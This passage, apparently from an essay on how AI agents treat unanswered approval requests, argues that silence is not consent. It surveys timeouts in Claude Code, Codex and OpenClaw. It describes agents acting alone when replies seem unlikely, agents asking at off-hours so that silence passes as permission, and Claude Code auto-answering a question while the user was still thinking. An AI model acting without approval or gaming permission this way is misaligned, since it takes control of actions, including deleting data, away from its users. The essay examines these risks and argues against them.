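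Software can also lose late answers. A user's bug report about the code editor Cursor, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, describes a question panel that stayed on screen after its time limit but ignored whatever the user submitted. The user thinks they have answered, but the agent's log records no reply. Many such cases would make people look less responsive in the records than they are.

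### Silence is not consent

One objection to this forecasting is that an agent that keeps lowering its estimate of the chance of a reply may talk itself into acting alone, reasoning that nobody will answer and that waiting does harm. The Electric Elves formula partly supports this objection, because it always includes acting alone as an option, and a lower reply rate makes the agent choose that option sooner.

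Silence is mainly evidence about whether the helper is available and has seen the request, so it is a mistake to treat it as weak agreement. A person who has not seen a request cannot have agreed to it. When silence is evidence about the answer, it may suggest that the answer is no, since some helpers delay giving bad news.

An agent should therefore settle what it is allowed to do before it compares the downsides of waiting. In the Electric Elves, users could forbid particular actions in particular situations, such as acting without asking in the last five minutes before a meeting, and the planner then discarded every plan that included them. A forbidden action stays forbidden however unlikely a reply becomes, so the agent can use the forecast only to choose among its remaining options, such as doing other work, asking another person with the authority to decide, or dropping the action.

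This separation also removes a bad incentive. If twelve hours of silence counted as permission, an agent could get approval for almost anything by asking a nine-to-five helper at nine in the evening. Even if nobody designed agents to do this, rewarding them for finished tasks could be enough to favour those that happen to ask at such times.

A user can decide in advance what should happen if they don't reply. Someone who writes "if I'm away, pick the chart colours yourself" has given permission, and their later silence only shows that the condition has been met. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide from the software company Aident, Mercer (2026) suggests allowing such defaults for choices about read-only research, but says the agent should stop and wait before deleting anything, making purchases, messaging outsiders or changing permissions.

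### Unanswered requests in current products

The makers of several current agents do not treat an unanswered approval request as a yes. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that a request for permission to use a tool can stay pending indefinitely. If the wait may be too long for the program to keep running, the program can exit and resume later from a saved session. Anthropic's sample code treats any response except "y" as a refusal.

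According to OpenAI's April 2026 documentation, *Codex App Server*, a task can have the status "waitingOnApproval". The user's program then has to send a decision on the action, such as accept, decline or cancel.

OpenClaw, another agent, gives people ten minutes to approve certain delegated actions, within an overall limit of 15.5 minutes that the model cannot change. OpenClaw returns any call that exceeds its overall limit as failed. This prevents unapproved actions, but it suits only people who respond quickly. At the reply speeds in the running example, 72% of requests would still be pending after ten minutes.

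Products have been less cautious with questions about how to do a task. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose an answer itself if the user had not responded within 60 seconds. It did this three times while the user was still thinking. That limit is shorter than the median gap before a developer's next message in the TraceLab logs.

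Anthropic soon changed the default so that questions wait for an answer, and made the time limit optional. Users can set it to 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. When the limit expires, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected in the question box, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. That option may be selected only because it was first in the list.

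Codex had a similar timer. Mercer reports that OpenAI documented an optional time limit after which Codex could answer a question itself, and that users still had no simple setting to turn it off at the end of July 2026.

Thariq, the Anthropic developer who built Claude Code's question tool, said on the forum Hacker News that the tool had a time limit because unanswered questions had been blocking long jobs. Thariq apologised, agreed that the limit should have been optional from the start, and said that the tool was not meant as a safety check, though some users had come to rely on it as one. That is understandable, because a question about method can contain a request for permission. If an agent asks whether to update a database in place or rebuild it from scratch, one of the options may delete data. An agent should send that choice as an approval request, so that it doesn't proceed without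 an answer when a timer meant for minor preferences runs out.
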